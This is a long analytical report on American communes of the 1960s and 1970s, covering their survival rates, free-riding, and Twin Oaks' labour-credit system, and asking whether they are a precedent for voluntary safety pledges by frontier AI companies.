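# Hippie communes as a precedent for voluntary safety rules among AI developers

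## The communes, the AI pledges and the argument that links them

A commune is a group of unrelated people who choose to live together and share property, income or work under common rules. Americans founded thousands of them between about 1965 and 1975. Most broke up within a few years, though some still exist. Communes are one kind of intentional community, a term for any group whose members choose to live together for a shared purpose, including ecovillages and religious colonies. No court or police force enforced a commune's rules for dividing chores, farm work and spending. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also promised to follow safety rules that no law imposes on them. The communes that lasted may therefore be a precedent for these companies, depending on how those communes lasted and how much a household of idealists has in common with a few competing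 firms.

### The commune wave

The size of the commune movement is uncertain. Turner (2005), in *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy*, cites estimates of a little over six hundred American communes in the two centuries before 1965 and between two thousand and six thousand in the seven years after, most of them founded between 1967 and 1970. Estimates of how many people lived in communes are even less certain. Bowdler (2021), in *The Countercultural Back-to-the-Land Movement*, reports one estimate of 750,000 to a million in the 1970s. He also notes that the similar figure cited for rural homesteaders comes from a sociologist who had studied 15,000 people in British Columbia and guessed the American total from that.

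*The Roots of the 1960s Communal Revival* (Miller, 1992) shows that the revival began before most Americans had heard the word "hippie". Tolstoy Farm in Washington State began in 1963 and Drop City in Colorado in May 1965. These dates contradict the common account that the communes began when hippies fled to the country to escape drugs and crime in their city neighbourhoods. Several founders came from older communal traditions, including the Catholic Worker houses for the poor, the Mennonites and the Jewish farm colonies of New Jersey. The wave also included many religious communities and some political ones, though the hippie communes were photographed the most.

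No reliable survey of the rural communes exists, so Bowdler pieces together a profile of their members from a mid-1970s survey of urban communes and a later one of homesteaders. Fewer than 1 per cent of the urban members described themselves as non-white, 78 per cent were in their twenties, and about half had college degrees. They were less privileged than their reputation suggests. 48 per cent reported a middle-class upbringing, compared with 46 per cent of the whole country, and a quarter had fathers in blue-collar jobs. Of the homesteaders, 73 per cent had never worked on a farm. Margaret Grundstein, whose memoir Bowdler uses as his opening case, finished a graduate degree at Yale in 1970, lost faith in protest after tanks drove through her neighbourhood, and moved with her husband and ten friends to 160 acres in Oregon. The group broke up in the late 1970s.

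Communes differed in what their members shared. At Drop City, three artists bought six acres of goat pasture for $450 and built domes out of car roofs so they could live rent-free and make art. Twin Oaks, founded in Virginia in 1967 by readers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner's utopian novel *Walden Two*, required every member to work under a system of labour credits. The Farm, a spiritual commune founded in Tennessee in 1971, grew to about 1,500 people who ran a joint economy, delivered their own babies and built their own telephone system.

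Commune members agreed more about what to reject. Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, calls them the New Communalists to distinguish them from the young radicals who were organising political parties and marches. The New Communalists had given up on politics as a way to change society and put their hopes in changed minds and small-scale tools. Many disliked formal authority of any kind. The founder of Tolstoy Farm wanted a life that needed no courts, jails or police, and Miller describes a widespread belief that anyone rescued from mainstream America and put in friendly surroundings would pitch in. Many communes therefore took whoever turned up.

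### Safety pledges

A safety pledge is an AI company's public promise to follow a safety practice that no law requires. The company may promise, for example, to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to let outside experts examine it, or to hold it back if the tests go badly. Some companies write their own pledges, and others sign joint ones. The most recent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed on 29 September 2026. The most important pledges come from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models of their time. These companies compete with one another for customers, researchers and computing power.

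### The free-rider problem

Both kinds of rule face the same difficulty, which a small farm can illustrate. Suppose ten people share a farm and split the harvest equally. A day's work by one person adds $100 to the harvest but takes effort and leisure that the person values at $40. If all ten work, the harvest is worth $1,000, each takes $100, and each is $60 better off. If one member doesn't work, the harvest falls to $900 and everyone's share to $90, but that member has given up no effort or leisure and so is $90 better off instead of $60.

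| Members who work | Each worker's net gain | Each idler's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $60 | – |
| 9 | $50 | $90 |
| 4 | $0 | $40 |
| 3 | –$10 | $30 |
| 0 | – | $0 |

Whatever the others do, a member who works adds only $10 to their own share, at a cost of $40, so they are always $30 better off staying in bed. If all ten reason this way, nobody works and they all end up with nothing, when they could have had $60 each. A member who takes the benefits of a shared effort without contributing to it is a free rider. The incentive to free ride depends on the size of the group. With two people on the farm, each worker would keep $50 of the $100 they produce, which is more than the $40 cost of working. With three, they would keep only about $33, which is less than the cost.

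Free riding was a familiar problem in communes. The Shakers, a celibate religious society of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, had "Winter Shakers", who arrived in the autumn, ate the community's food through the winter and left when the spring work began. Miller reports that hippie communes had freeloaders too. He thinks communes inherently attract them, because a reliable commune offers lifelong support to people who are unable or unwilling to contribute.

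There are two obvious repairs. The group can make idleness cost more than $30, or it can tie each member's share to the work that member does, as labour credits do. (A third possibility is that some members enjoy the work or believe in it, so that their $40 cost was never really $40. Much of the writing on communes is about how groups produce members like that.)

For an AI company, the day in the field corresponds to something like a three-month delay for safety testing. The company that waits bears the cost, while every company and everyone else benefits from a smaller chance of a disaster or of a public backlash against AI. The companies' position is harder than the farmers' in two respects. The farmers eat what they grow, but a safety test mostly protects people outside the company that pays for it. A company that skips the test may also take its rivals' customers while they wait, whereas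 a commune member who stays in bed gains nothing from the others' tiredness.

### Two meanings of "without enforcement"

In this report, a norm is a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow, and they disapprove when someone breaks it. A sanction is any penalty the group imposes on a member who breaks a rule, from disapproval to expulsion. Outside enforcement is enforcement by courts, police or regulators.

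People who admire the communes tend to say that they kept their rules "without enforcement", which is broadly true if it means that the state didn't enforce them. No sheriff would arrest a member of Twin Oaks for falling behind on labour credits, and when the authorities did take an interest in communes, it was usually to raid them for drugs or declare their plumbing unfit. The phrase is plainly false of Twin Oaks, though, if it means that rule-breakers faced no consequences at all. Bowdler describes its system as one of "social coercion" that reinforced the power of an elite of managers.

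Tolstoy Farm came much closer to having no sanctions. Its members rejected all regulations except one, which was that nobody could be forced to leave. The founder reasoned that people who could not expel each other would have to settle their differences properly. According to Miller, the communal farmhouse filled with newcomers, some of them runaways and mental patients, and in 1968 a troubled teenage girl set a fire that burned it to the ground. Some of the older residents, who had by then built houses elsewhere on the land, were reportedly not very sorry. The founder later left. In 1990 the farm still had 27 adults and 22 children, but they lived as separate families who shared a milk cow and a Sunday potluck. This history gives little support to rules without sanctions, though the missing sanction may not be the only cause of what happened. The farm also admitted anyone who came, and either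 policy might have been enough to end the common household.

If communes lasted without state enforcement but with strong sanctions of their own, they are a precedent for voluntary AI safety pledges only where other companies, employees or customers will punish a company for breaking its pledge.

### Shared ancestry

Some people in the computer industry had ties to the communes, which Turner has documented through the career of Stewart Brand. In 1968 Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books for people setting up communes. That December he operated a video camera for the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team was giving the first public demonstration of a computer with a mouse, keyboard and screen. Engelbart and his chief engineer later visited a commune called Libre. In the 1980s a former resident of the Hog Farm, a travelling commune, brought Brand the idea that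 became the WELL, an influential early online forum.

The link between the communes and the computer industry is easy to overstate. Brand wrote in *Time* in 1995 that the computer revolution was the real legacy of the hippies. Turner treats this claim as a myth with some truth in it, since the military paid for much of Engelbart's work and the ideas behind it came largely from wartime and cold-war research. The computer people took a way of thinking about tools and networks from the communes, but there is no sign that they took any method of getting shared chores done. Turner adds that the New Communalists' rejection of politics undermined daily government in all but the most rule-bound communes, so an industry that inherited their outlook would have got it from people who were mostly bad at keeping rules.

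A historical link between the communes and computing does not make the communes a precedent for AI developers. One case is a precedent for another when the two groups face a similar problem under similar conditions, so a Shaker village with no connection to computing could qualify where the Hog Farm did not. Some AI founders live communally today, but this doesn't strengthen the argument, because house rules bind only the residents and not the companies they run. *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, by Ruiz and You, reports on visits to San Francisco group houses, some of them full of AI start-up founders and some with chore quotas, points and leaderboards.

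### The argument in four premises

The case for treating communes as a precedent has to rest on an argument, then, and it can be put as follows.

1. Some communes kept shared rules for decades.
2. They did so without enforcement.
3. Identifiable features of those communes explain why they succeeded.
4. AI companies have those features, or could acquire them.

If all four hold, safety pledges among AI companies can last without a law behind them.

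No sustained published version of this argument seems to exist, although a brief search could easily have missed one. This report assembles it from two separate literatures, the history and sociology of communes and the study of AI governance. Writers on AI governance have usually compared AI with other technologies. The research organisation RAND, for instance, examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases in which private groups restrained themselves with little government involvement, and found only six that seemed somewhat similar to AI. They include the 1939 effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists to keep research on nuclear fission out of print, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed limits on genetic engineering.

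These cases resemble the AI pledges more closely than any commune does, because the Center on Long-Term Risk selected for efforts to prevent harm to third parties, which is not the purpose of a commune's cooking rota. But there are only six cases, and such efforts were more likely when the government seemed ready to intervene, as it usually did afterwards. They therefore provide little evidence about how voluntary rules fare over decades when the state stays away. The best reason to study communes is that there are thousands of them and a few have lasted half a century.

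"How long communes lasted and how far the figures can be trusted" covers Premise 1. The main difficulty is that a commune can outlive its rules. *The Evolution of American Spiritual Communities, 1965–2009* (Miller, 2010) follows several communes that survived. The Twelve Tribes, a Christian group that began in Tennessee in 1972, still lived much as its founders had intended. The Farm survived too, but in 1983 its members voted to end the shared economy, and hundreds left. A count of surviving communes would score both as successes, even though The Farm had given up its rule on sharing. The comparison with AI needs a count of surviving rules, because a company can clearly outlast its pledge.

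"How communes got members to follow rules" examines premise 2 by looking at which sanctions communes used. The evidence from Twin Oaks already suggests that the premise holds only in its weaker sense, that communes enforced their rules without the state but with plenty of sanctions.

Premise 3 needs the most space because it has several candidate features, which four sections examine: "Requirements that are costly to accept", "Consensus and other ways of deciding", "Leaving the group" and "Shared belief and identity". The best-known list of such features comes from the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), she explained the survival of communes by their commitment mechanisms, practices that tie members to a group, such as giving up property on joining. According to an outline of her theory by the podcast Talking About Organizations, she also found that communes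 whose members were mainly escaping from society tended to fail, since people can agree on what they are running from without agreeing on any rules. A feature that long-lived communes share need not be what kept them alive. Twin Oaks, for example, had labour credits but also sold hammocks to a national chain of shops, and Bowdler attributes its survival partly to each.

That leaves premise 4, which depends on both literatures. "What AI companies have pledged and how far they have complied" covers the companies' side, and each section on a feature examines whether that feature could carry over. The same doubt applies in every case, which is whether a company corresponds to a commune or to a member of one. Commune members are people who eat together and can be shamed in person, whereas the parties to a joint AI pledge are corporations with shareholders and rivals. If a company is more like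 a commune, the closer comparison is with agreements between separate communes, and "Agreements among separate communes and among rival companies" examines how well those held.

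## How long communes lasted and how far the figures can be trusted

Premise 1 is that some communes kept shared rules for decades. Nobody seems to have measured how long communes kept their rules, so the evidence has to come from how long the communes lasted. Those figures are mostly guesswork for the hippie era and better for the nineteenth century, but nineteenth-century communes attracted very different people.

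### How many there were and how many are left

To calculate a survival rate, we need to know how many communes started and how many were still going. The fullest list of starts is in Timothy Miller's 1999 history of the 1960s communes. According to the publisher's description at University Press Audiobooks, Miller drew on more than five hundred interviews, and the book includes a directory of communes with their dates of origin and dissolution. A reviewer quoted by the bookseller Fishpond put the number of communes in the appendices at more than 1,600. Miller seems to think the list is far from complete. In a foreword to Fairfield's *The Modern Utopian* (2010), he wrote that there were thousands of countercultural communes and "probably tens of thousands", whereas Turner's highest estimate is six thousand.

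The number of survivors is just as imprecise. According to the publisher, "hundreds" of the communes were still going when Miller's book came out. If that means 200, the survival rate over roughly a quarter of a century was about 12 per cent of the communes on his list, 3 per cent of Turner's six thousand, or 1 per cent of a possible twenty thousand. The rates would be higher if "hundreds" means more than 200. No count for 2025 or 2026 seems to exist.

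Directories of living communities don't supply the missing figures. The main one comes from the Foundation (formerly Fellowship) for Intentional Community, a federation with more than 1,400 communities in its database. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig 2019) surveyed these communities, and the 215 usable responses came from groups averaging just under 19 years old. A typical group had started around 2000, so long after the hippie era.

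In *A Communitarian Conundrum*, Miller (2011) tried to add up the adults in the American communities listed in the 2007 directory. He got about 10,000 and did not trust the answer. One group had listed 1,060 members, although most of its sites were abroad, and the Bruderhof, a Christian group with a few thousand members, had given no number. Many communities also stay out of the directory. Miller knew of one with about 60 residents that did so because officials in its county had bulldozed two others. He supposed that there were 5,000 communities in the country, not counting Catholic orders, Hutterites and Mormon fundamentalists, and called this "the wildest guess of all".

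### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

People who write about communes often say that 90 per cent of them fail. The Foundation for Intentional Community has advertised an interview about what "the successful 10%" do. A reader commenting on the Foundation's essay *The Value of Community* (2017) applied the figure to the hippie communes of the 1960s and 1970s.

The likely source is a 2003 handbook for founders by Diana Leafe Christian, who edited the magazine *Communities* for many years. Life Itself's *Notes on Creating a Life Together by Diana Leafe Christian* quotes her as writing that most aspiring groups, "probably 90 percent", never get off the ground because they can't find land, don't have enough money or fall out with each other. These groups never built a commune, so the figure doesn't measure how long communes last. But Christian also writes, more loosely, that "roughly 90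 percent of new communities fail", and readers could easily have merged the two statements.

Neither statement is based on a count. Christian visited dozens of communities and interviewed scores of founders, which is a good way to learn what founders do, but it doesn't reliably show how many groups gave up before they had a site to visit. In *Question re failure rate of forming groups*, posted to a mailing list for people in cohousing (neighbourhoods whose residents own their homes and share a common building), Heinich (2010) cited from memory a failure rate of 90 per cent for communities and 75 per cent for cohousing. In the same thread Ragland (2010) doubted, apparently rightly, that such numbers could be "based on strong data".

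Bill Metcalf, a historian who has visited more than a hundred communities, gives a more useful estimate in Andreas and Wagner's *Realizing Utopia* (2012). Of the communities that do start, he thinks about half collapse within two years and perhaps half of the rest before the end of the fifth. Most of those that reach five years, in his view, carry on indefinitely. This too is an observer's impression, not a count. If he and Christian are both right, then out of 100 planned communes, 10 get built, 5 last two years, and 2 or 3 last five. By then, 97 or 98 per cent of the plans have failed, but only about 75 per cent of the communes that were built.

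### Religious and secular communes in the nineteenth century

The best-known survival statistic based on a dataset comes from *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000), by the anthropologist Richard Sosis. He took 200 nineteenth-century American communes from a historical catalogue and compared the year-by-year survival of the religious and secular ones. The religious communes did better by a factor of about four, even after he controlled for the type of movement a commune belonged to, the year it was founded, and the historical period.

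Some later writers take this factor to mean that religious communes were four times as likely to survive each year, and others that secular communes were up to four times as likely to dissolve each year. Only the second reading makes sense. If a secular commune has an 88 per cent chance of surviving the year, four times that chance would be 352 per cent.

A small difference in yearly risk becomes a large difference in survival over time. If, for illustration, every secular commune had a 12 per cent risk of dissolving each year and every religious one a 3 per cent risk, the share surviving after *n* years would be 0.88<sup>*n*</sup> for the secular communes and 0.97<sup>*n*</sup> for the religious ones.

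| Years since founding | Secular communes alive | Religious communes alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 53% | 86% |
| 10 | 28% | 74% |
| 25 | 4% | 47% |

After one year, the two kinds of commune have survived at similar rates. After 25 years, the share of religious communes still going is more than eleven times that of the others, although the others' yearly risk of failure has been four times as high throughout. The claim that "90 per cent fail" therefore means little unless it gives a period. Nine communes in ten are gone after 18 years at a yearly risk of 12 per cent, and after about 76 years at 3 per cent.

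An older study, by Stephan and Stephan, gives a similar ratio. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) reports that the study examined 143 communes from between 1776 and 1900 and found that 63 per cent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones. If the risk of ending was the same every year, it was about 4.5 per cent a year for religious communes and about 16 per cent for secular ones, which is 3.5 to 4 times as high. The agreement with Sosis adds less support than it seems to, because both studies cover American communes of much the same period and probably include many of the same ones.

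Some of the difference may also be due to things that tended to accompany religion. Many of the long-lived religious communes were groups of immigrants who had left Europe together and settled in an enclave. Rubin and colleagues suggest that such groups may have lasted because language and belief cut them off from their neighbours, whether or not members were satisfied with communal life. None of the factors Sosis controlled for directly measured language, wealth or land. His comparison shows that religious communes outlasted secular ones, but it can't show how long the same people would have stayed together without religion.

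Missing records are another problem. A commune that broke up after four months in 1840 may have left no records, so the surviving lists probably make communes of every kind look more durable than they were. The effect on the comparison between religious and secular communes is harder to predict. The lists would understate the religious advantage if churches tended to record even their failures, and overstate it if short-lived sects left fewer records than short-lived socialist colonies.

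One advantage of studying hippie communes is that researchers could talk to people who had lived in them. Deborah Altus, who wrote *The Value of Community*, interviewed former members for Miller's project in the mid-1990s. One man travelled many miles to talk about a group he had belonged to for a few weeks nearly thirty years earlier, and another person had written a book-length manuscript about a commune that lasted a couple of months. A nineteenth-century catalogue would very probably have left out groups like these.

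### Modern communes

There is much less evidence on whether the religious advantage held in the hippie era. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki found in 1980 that religious communes broke up less often than political and countercultural ones. But his regression had only 37 cases, as Bader and colleagues point out.

Their own study is the largest modern test, although it covers the 1990s. They assembled 550 North American communities from the 1995 and 2000 editions of the Fellowship's directory. When a community from the earlier edition was missing from the later one, they searched for it in newsletters, telephone listings and the internet, and found over two dozen that had only moved or changed their names. They wrote to the 151 still unaccounted for at their last known addresses and got 55 replies. They dropped the other 96, which left 454 communes, of which 85, or 19 per cent, had disbanded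 within the five years.

Bader and colleagues accept that many of the 96 missing communes had probably folded. If all of them had, the five-year loss would be 33 per cent, still far below the three-quarters of new communities that Metcalf estimates are gone by their fifth year. The two figures are compatible because most communes in a directory have already survived the period in which Metcalf thinks most losses occur.

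Religious communes again survived more often, but by a smaller margin. Over the five years, 86 per cent of them survived, compared with 78 per cent of the secular ones. Assuming a constant risk, about 3 per cent of religious communes and 5 per cent of secular ones dissolved each year. A secular commune was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to dissolve in a given year, whereas Sosis had found it four times as likely.

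When Bader and colleagues allowed for other differences between the communes, including their size, age, leadership and ownership of land, the religious advantage was no longer statistically significant. Land ownership, size and age were significant. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving). Larger communes also had better odds, and the odds rose by about 8 per cent with each year of a commune's age. Religious communes in the sample were on average about three and a half years older than secular ones, but they were less likely to own their land.

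From this they concluded that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival and that earlier researchers had almost always got the answer wrong. Their numbers don't quite support so firm a conclusion. Because many communes had left questions blank, adding the other factors cut the sample from 454 to 233. After the adjustment, the religious communes' odds of survival were still about 1.5 times those of the secular ones, down from about 1.8 times. With 233 communes, an advantage of that size is hard to distinguish from no advantage. Religion probably helped modern communes less than it seems to have helped those of the nineteenth century, and may not have helped them at all.

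The finding about age has two possible explanations. Communes may become sturdier as they get older, because members learn to settle disputes and build up savings. Or fragile communes may fail early and leave the sturdy ones behind, without any commune becoming sturdier. The difference matters when judging a safety pledge that has lasted three years. If communes get sturdier with age, the pledge may be stronger than when the company made it. If the fragile ones are dropping out, its survival shows only that nothing has yet happened that would break it.

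### Whether a long life is success

Kanter counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years, about one generation. Other scholars have objected that this threshold is arbitrary and ignores what the members were trying to do. Altus adds that a short-lived commune can still matter a great deal. New Harmony, the socialist settlement that Robert Owen founded in Indiana, lasted only from 1825 to 1827, but some of its people worked for social reforms for years afterwards. Many of the former commune members Altus interviewed had gone on to food co-operatives and alternative schools.

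Her clearest case is a household of three women in Pittsburgh who agreed at the start to stay together for five to ten years. They stayed for eleven, parted as friends and wrote a book about it. The household failed Kanter's test, even though it lasted a year longer than the maximum the women had agreed to.

Rubin and colleagues propose judging communities by satisfaction instead of longevity. They asked a representative of each community to rate 13 statements about how it made decisions, for example that the process was fair to all involved, and combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.7. A community's age had no significant relation to its score and accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. This suggests that longevity and satisfaction are different things, but the survey could reach only communities that still existed. If dissatisfied communities tend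 to break up, the survey missed the ones that would have shown a link. The scale also covers only decision-making, and members can be happy with how decisions are made while the commune achieves none of its aims.

The reader who cited the 90 per cent figure also made the best case, in reply to Altus, for judging communes by how long they last. He argued that longevity is perhaps the only measure that fits every community, and that people are unlikely to abandon a commune that still works for them. The first point is good, because a researcher can't easily compare an ecovillage's carbon emissions with a monastery's prayers. The second is weaker, because communes also close for reasons that have little to do with whether they work. Bader and colleagues heard from one in California that closed after four years because the land was sold, and from another that dissolved when family demands took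 up its key members' time.

For communes, the critics of longevity as a measure of success seem to have the stronger argument. Members live with the results, so their opinion of them should count for a lot. That reasoning doesn't apply to a safety pledge, which mainly protects outsiders. If every frontier AI company agreed to stop testing its models for dangerous abilities, the companies might all be very satisfied with the decision, but it would still fail everyone the tests were meant to protect.

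A group can also outlast its rules, as The Farm did. Miller found that some spiritual communities that outlived the 1960s had deposed leaders whose orders had once been binding. The Amana Colonies, a German religious settlement in Iowa, ended communal living in 1932 but kept their church and their collectively owned land. They still bury their dead in order of death rather than in family plots.

A commune's rules can't last longer than the commune, so the survival rates above are upper limits on the share of communes that kept their rules. The true figures could be much lower. Suppose, again for illustration, that a commune has a 3 per cent chance of dissolving each year and a separate 3 per cent chance each year of dropping its founding rule. After 25 years, 47 per cent of such communes would still exist, but only 22 per cent would still exist and have kept the rule.

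Premise 1 is only that *some* communes kept their rules for decades, and a few examples are enough to establish that. The Twelve Tribes is one from the hippie era. The Hutterites, who hold their property in common, provide older ones, including a South Dakota colony that Metcalf says was 138 years old in 2012. But these examples don't show how often groups that adopt a demanding rule still keep it ten or twenty-five years later, and that figure would help to predict how long a safety pledge will last.

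A fair test of a pledge is whether the company still follows the rule and has done so even when it was expensive. Like the women in Pittsburgh, a company could promise to keep a rule only for a stated period or until a law replaced it, and it would have succeeded if it kept the rule for that long.

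## How communes got members to follow rules

Morning Star Ranch in California and Drop City in Colorado had about as few rules and penalties as any commune, and both were gone by 1973. Twin Oaks opened in 1967, soon had a work quota and a bookkeeping system, and is still running. These cases count against a strong reading of Premise 2, that the communes that lasted did without enforcement. On that reading, communes with few rules and no penalties should have survived about as well as strict ones. Three communes can't prove much, particularly since one of them was bulldozed, but former residents have described all three in enough detail to show where the work stopped getting done and why.

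### Two communes with almost no rules

Morning Star began in 1966 on 31 acres near the town of Occidental. The owner, Lou Gottlieb, played bass in a successful folk trio and had come to believe private property was a sin. He and his friend Ramón Sender agreed to let anyone onto the land. The first residents were mostly artists from comfortable backgrounds, and for one summer the arrangement worked. According to Sonoma Magazine's *The Psychedelic Rise and Fall of Two Sonoma Communes* (2017), people did jobs when they needed doing, and a resident called Rain Jacopetti cooked most of the meals.

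In 1967 the Diggers, a San Francisco group who gave away food, began running a free bus to the ranch, and *Time* published a story about it. The population rose to nearly 150. Jacopetti returned from visiting her family to find strangers living in her rooms. Nobody had told them to stay out, because that would have limited their freedom. She and her husband soon moved back to the city. Cindy Read took over the kitchen. One evening the diners left her with dozens of dirty plates, which she smashed and threw in the bin. The ranch had no governing body that either woman could complain to. Sender once ejected four troublemakers, but the decision tormented Gottlieb.

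Meanwhile, the county was trying to shut the ranch down. A neighbour complained about campfires, nudity and sex within sight of his land, and a septic problem caused a hepatitis outbreak. Deputies raided the ranch looking for drugs and runaways. One court order, quoted by the Sonoma State University Library, forbade residents to defecate or have sex in view of the public road. In September 1967 Gottlieb was ordered to empty the ranch. When people refused to leave, he had to put them under citizen's arrest to avoid heavier fines, and he still owed nearly $18,500. He deeded the land to God, but a judge ruled that God couldn't take possession. The bulldozers came in October 1969 according to the Sonoma Independent, or by 1971 according to The Press Democrat's *Plans to sell Morningstar Ranch*.

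The county ended Morning Star, and it might have done so however well the residents behaved. When Gottlieb rebuilt the bathhouse to meet the building code, an inspector condemned it anyway. In 1973 the county also bulldozed Wheeler Ranch, a more remote commune nearby where many of Gottlieb's residents had gone. Sender thought Wheeler Ranch was gradually becoming a workable community, but he described Morning Star as 99 per cent chaos and said it "never would have worked". His opinion deserves some weight, because he helped to found Morning Star and, as Miller notes, had earlier lived with the Bruderhof, a much stricter group. The two cooks had also reached their breaking points over rooms and plates, which had nothing to do with the county. But the commune's internal problems and the county's actions were partly connected, since overcrowding with no rules about sanitation gave the inspectors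 much of their case.

Drop City is better evidence, because the authorities mostly left it alone. Local people resented the residents and an official stopped their food stamps, but the accounts of its end don't mention the county closing it. Clark Richert, one of the founders, recalls in Westword's *Drop City, America’s Boldest, Most Far-Out Commune, Left a Surprising Legacy* that the only rule was that there were no bosses. Anyone could withdraw money from the commune's bank account.

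Accounts differ on what went wrong there. The World Journal, a local newspaper, reports that a festival brought in hundreds of people and that by 1968 freeloaders, drug abusers and teenage runaways had overrun the commune. JoAnn Bernofsky, another founder, said it had become "everything I wanted to escape from". Richert calls the story that the commune was overrun a myth. He says he never saw more than 40 people living there, the stable population was about 14, and the biggest problem was that they didn't make enough money. He left in 1968 because his pregnant wife needed more protein than the commune's rice and beans supplied. Peter Rabbit, a poet who stayed longer, wrote that strangers later slept everywhere and the remaining members spent their time feeding runaways and addicts and cleaning up after them.

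The two explanations, a shortage of money and a lack of rules, are easier to reconcile than Clark Richert allows. His *Drop City*, a page on his website, says that the open bank account didn't last long once people began flocking in after the national press coverage. A commune that lets any visitor empty its account will run short of money because it has no rule about who can make withdrawals. By 1973 the last residents had gone. Vandals attacked the domes, some of which burned, and the absent owners sold the land to a neighbour, who turned it into a truck-repair yard.

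Rabbit later helped the painter Dean Fleming start Libre, which is also in southern Colorado and still exists. Fleming had seen Drop City and thought its policy of welcoming everybody was "a disaster". Libre chose its members and, according to Spanish Peaks Country's *Libre*, required them to build their own homes. Drop City and Libre are close to a controlled comparison, because Libre involved some of the same people in the same region a few years later. The comparison is imperfect because residents with their own houses share fewer things and need fewer rules about them.

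In communes without rules, some members still had more power than others. Grundstein (2015) recalls in *Building Utopia* that "if you had cash you had say" in her Oregon commune, which shared money without a plan or discussion. When one member wanted to build a catamaran and sail to Indonesia, friends who had cash began supplying timber, glue and nails, though the group never decided to pay for a boat.

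Among AI companies, the equivalent of open land is a joint pledge that any company can sign and none can be expelled from. Companies will sign it readily, including some that never meant to comply. But a selective pledge solves less for AI companies than selective membership did for Libre. People Libre turned away couldn't eat its food, but a company outside a pledge still competes with those that signed.

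### Labour credits at Twin Oaks

Twin Oaks has one compulsory job, washing the dishes. According to Salon's *I worked hard for no pay and I dug it* (2013), the members found early on that nobody would choose to do it. They choose the rest of their work, within a system that has changed only in its details since the 1970s.

Each member must work a fixed number of hours a week for the commune, called the quota. Twin Oaks currently sets it at 38.5 hours for each of its 85 or so adults. In return, the commune provides housing, food, healthcare and some spending money. The quota includes jobs that people elsewhere do in their free time, such as cooking, mowing the lawn and looking after children. Less than half of the work brings in money.

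At Twin Oaks, an hour of any work except childcare has earned one credit since about 1976. Early members had tried to copy Skinner's novel, in which cleaning sewers earned more credit per hour than tending flowers. *Working on the Good Life at Twin Oaks Community*, a member's account published by GEO in 2001, describes two problems with varying the rates. When the group set them together, people argued over whose job was the worst. When each person set their own, two members could be canning tomatoes side by side and earning different amounts. Childcare earns partial credit because a child needs looking after 24 hours a day, and at full credit the commune could support only one or two children.

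In BackStory's *Inside an Intentional Community*, long-time resident Keenan Dakota explains that a couple of members draw up worksheets each week to make sure somebody is cooking dinner and minding the children. Members record and total their own hours, and nobody clocks them in. Any hours above the quota go into a personal vacation balance, and any shortfall comes out of it.

Here is an invented week for a Twin Oaks member under the current quota. Each job in it does earn credit there, as does time off sick.

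| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Making tofu | 12 |
| Vegetable garden | 9 |
| Office work | 6 |
| Cooking dinner | 5 |
| Off sick | 4 |
| Washing communal clothes | 3 |
| Washing dishes | 2 |
| **Total** | **41** |
| Quota | 38.5 |
| **Added to vacation balance** | **2.5** |

A member called Valerie told kaur.space, a website about work, that people who work exactly the quota get three weeks of vacation. Someone who worked 41 hours a week for 46 weeks, instead of the quota of 38.5, would save 115 hours, or about three more weeks, and could take six weeks off. This seems to be normal, since C.A.L.L. (2013), a magazine about communes, reported that most members saved up extra credits and took six to eight weeks off a year.

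If our member had recorded only 33.5 hours, the commune would have deducted 5 hours from the balance. A member with a negative balance owes the commune work and is in what residents call the "labor hole." Members in the hole still get dinner every evening, and according to the 2001 account, a tenant behind on the rent faces eviction much sooner than they do.

The credits therefore work differently from a wage. On the ten-person farm described earlier, a member who stayed in bed was $30 better off. Under a credit system, they would owe the group a day's work later. If they expect to make up that work, they gain nothing by idling, because the later work offsets about all the benefit of the rest. The commune doesn't have to take away anyone's food to get this result. But it depends on members expecting to make up the work, and someone who plans to leave next month has much less reason to expect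 that.

A commune with a labor quota needs some way to deal with members who fall behind on their work. At East Wind, a Missouri commune with about 75 members, anyone more than 105 hours behind, or three full weeks of the 35-hour quota, has to attend a meeting about the problem, according to the commune's *Our Labor System*. Someone who started level and fell 10 hours short every week would reach that point in the eleventh week. This is slow, but it gives a member who has been ill or unhappy a couple of months to recover before a meeting is required.

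Members of Twin Oaks have also lowered their work quota, from 45.5 hours in 2001 to 44 in 2007 and 42 in 2013. The 2001 account compares cutting the quota to cutting taxes, which is popular until someone has to say which services should go. It also points out that the quota means little without the list of work that counts towards it. If the commune gave credit for exercise and juggling practice, as some members have proposed, members could meet a higher quota and still do less useful work.

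An AI company could keep a similar account for safety. It might promise to spend a set share of its computing power on safety testing, publish the figure every quarter, and add any shortfall to the next quarter's target. This would be easier to check than a promise to test "thoroughly", and a company that missed its target in one busy quarter would not have to abandon the pledge. But the company could not be left to decide for itself what counts as safety work. Twin Oaks members who want a looser definition of work live with the people who would have to do the extra cooking, and an AI company would lack that check.

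### Why breaches are easy to see in a commune

A Twin Oaks member could easily write down hours they never worked. According to the 2001 account, people who round to the nearest hour may round up more often than down. If each of the 85 adults claimed one extra hour a week, the commune would lose 85 hours of work, more than two full members contribute. The account's explanation is that cheating stays small because members work for the friends they had dinner with the night before.

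Those friends know who was in the garden on Tuesday because they were there too, and they notice when nobody has cooked because there is no dinner, so they don't need to inspect anyone's records. East Wind says that among its 75 people, it becomes evident when someone is having difficulty contributing. If enough members want it, they can also require a person to be open about how they have spent their hours. This monitoring takes very little effort because people do it as they go about their ordinary lives.

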